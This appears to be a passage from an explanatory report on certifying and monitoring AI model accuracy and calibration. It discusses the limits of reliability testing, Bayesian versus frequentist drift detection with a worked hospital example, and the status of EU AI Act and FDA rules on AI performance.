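Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers can often predict modest failure rates accurately if the test cases are statistically representative of operational use, and they cite industrial experience in which later use confirmed such predictions. Very low failure rates are difficult to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a 10-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a test of one copy would take over a million years on average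 to produce a single failure. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years.

The assistant makes ordinary errors often enough that their rate is relatively easy to measure. Rare, dangerous errors, like aircraft failures, take far more data to measure. To certify with 95% confidence that at most one answer in a million recommends a lethal dose, a developer would need to grade about 3 million answers and find none that do.

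Updates are a further problem because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program. Engineers seem to gain confidence in a fix only by running the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. AI companies often replace the whole model after a few months, so a certificate for a very low error rate could expire before anyone had collected the evidence to certify the next version.

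### A probability for a new deployment

The hospital may want to know how likely it is that "90% sure" will be calibrated in February. A frequentist certificate based on January's answers does not give that probability. A Bayesian can give one, but has to start with a prior, a probability assigned before seeing the new data.

Suppose one developer thinks accuracy has a 20% chance of dropping to 82.5% in February and an 80% chance of staying at 90%. For that developer, the probability that a given February answer is right is 0.2 × 0.825 + 0.8 × 0.90, or 88.5%. A second developer, who thinks the drop has a 50% chance, gets 86.25%. Grading a million more answers from January would not settle the disagreement, because both developers already agree about January.

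February's grades do help. Suppose 83 of the first 100 are right. The gambler's capital would be 0.917⁸³ × 1.75¹⁷, or about 9.9. This is also the ratio by which a Bayesian multiplies the odds of a fall:

| | First developer | Second developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a fall, before the grades | 20% | 50% |
| Odds, before the grades | 0.25 | 1 |
| Odds, after the grades | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| Chance of a fall, after the grades | 71% | 91% |

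The frequentist monitor has not reached 20, so it raises no alarm, whereas both Bayesians now think a fall is likely. The first developer might reasonably check more answers immediately. But the 71% is unreliable if the prior was chosen carelessly, and a developer who wants to sell the assistant has an incentive to choose a favourable prior. The two developers also considered only two possible accuracies, so if February's true accuracy were 60%, neither could discover it without revising the model.

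A developer can make the prior less arbitrary by basing it on earlier deployments. The prior is then reliable only to the extent that the next deployment resembles the earlier ones, which the frequentist argument about 19 hospitals also assumes. Trusting such a developer's 20% forecasts requires knowing whether they are calibrated, and checking that takes many deployments.

*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines the two approaches. It builds prediction sets with a Bayesian method but adds a "deployment certificate" that does not assume the Bayesian model is right. The certificate starts with the target error rate and adds several allowances. One covers errors in estimating how the mix of cases has changed. This allowance is a product of two quantities, so it is zero if either the weights are correct or the scores behave the same way for every kind of case. Another covers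 any shift that is not purely a change in the mix. The paper warns that "absence of alarm is not evidence of safety" and that only labelled audits can resolve what the monitor cannot detect.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on performance after the system goes on the market. High-risk systems include those for certain uses in hiring, credit and medicine, but many uses of a general chatbot fall outside these rules.

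Article 15 does not mention calibration. A provider could declare that a system is 90% accurate without showing that the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. The article sets no error rate for the declared figure, and it leaves the choice of metric largely to the provider and to technical standards.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays in preparing the standards and in setting up national frameworks for assessing compliance. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for embedded ones.

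In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI. Its main guidance on them, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is still a nonbinding draft from January 2025. The draft includes advice on validating performance and an example of a model card, a short summary of a model for its users. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that completing the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

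The FDA's draft recommends that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring performance after release. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the agency's explanation that performance in real-world environments "may change or degrade over time". But MedTech Dive reports that such plans typically aren't required for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most AI-enabled devices have taken this route. The FDA may require a plan for new types of device or as a condition of premarket approval, its strictest route.

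Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can get specified changes to a model authorised in advance, together with the tests that each new version must pass. The FDA has completed its guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The rules for generative AI, including chatbots, are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before release and monitor them afterwards.
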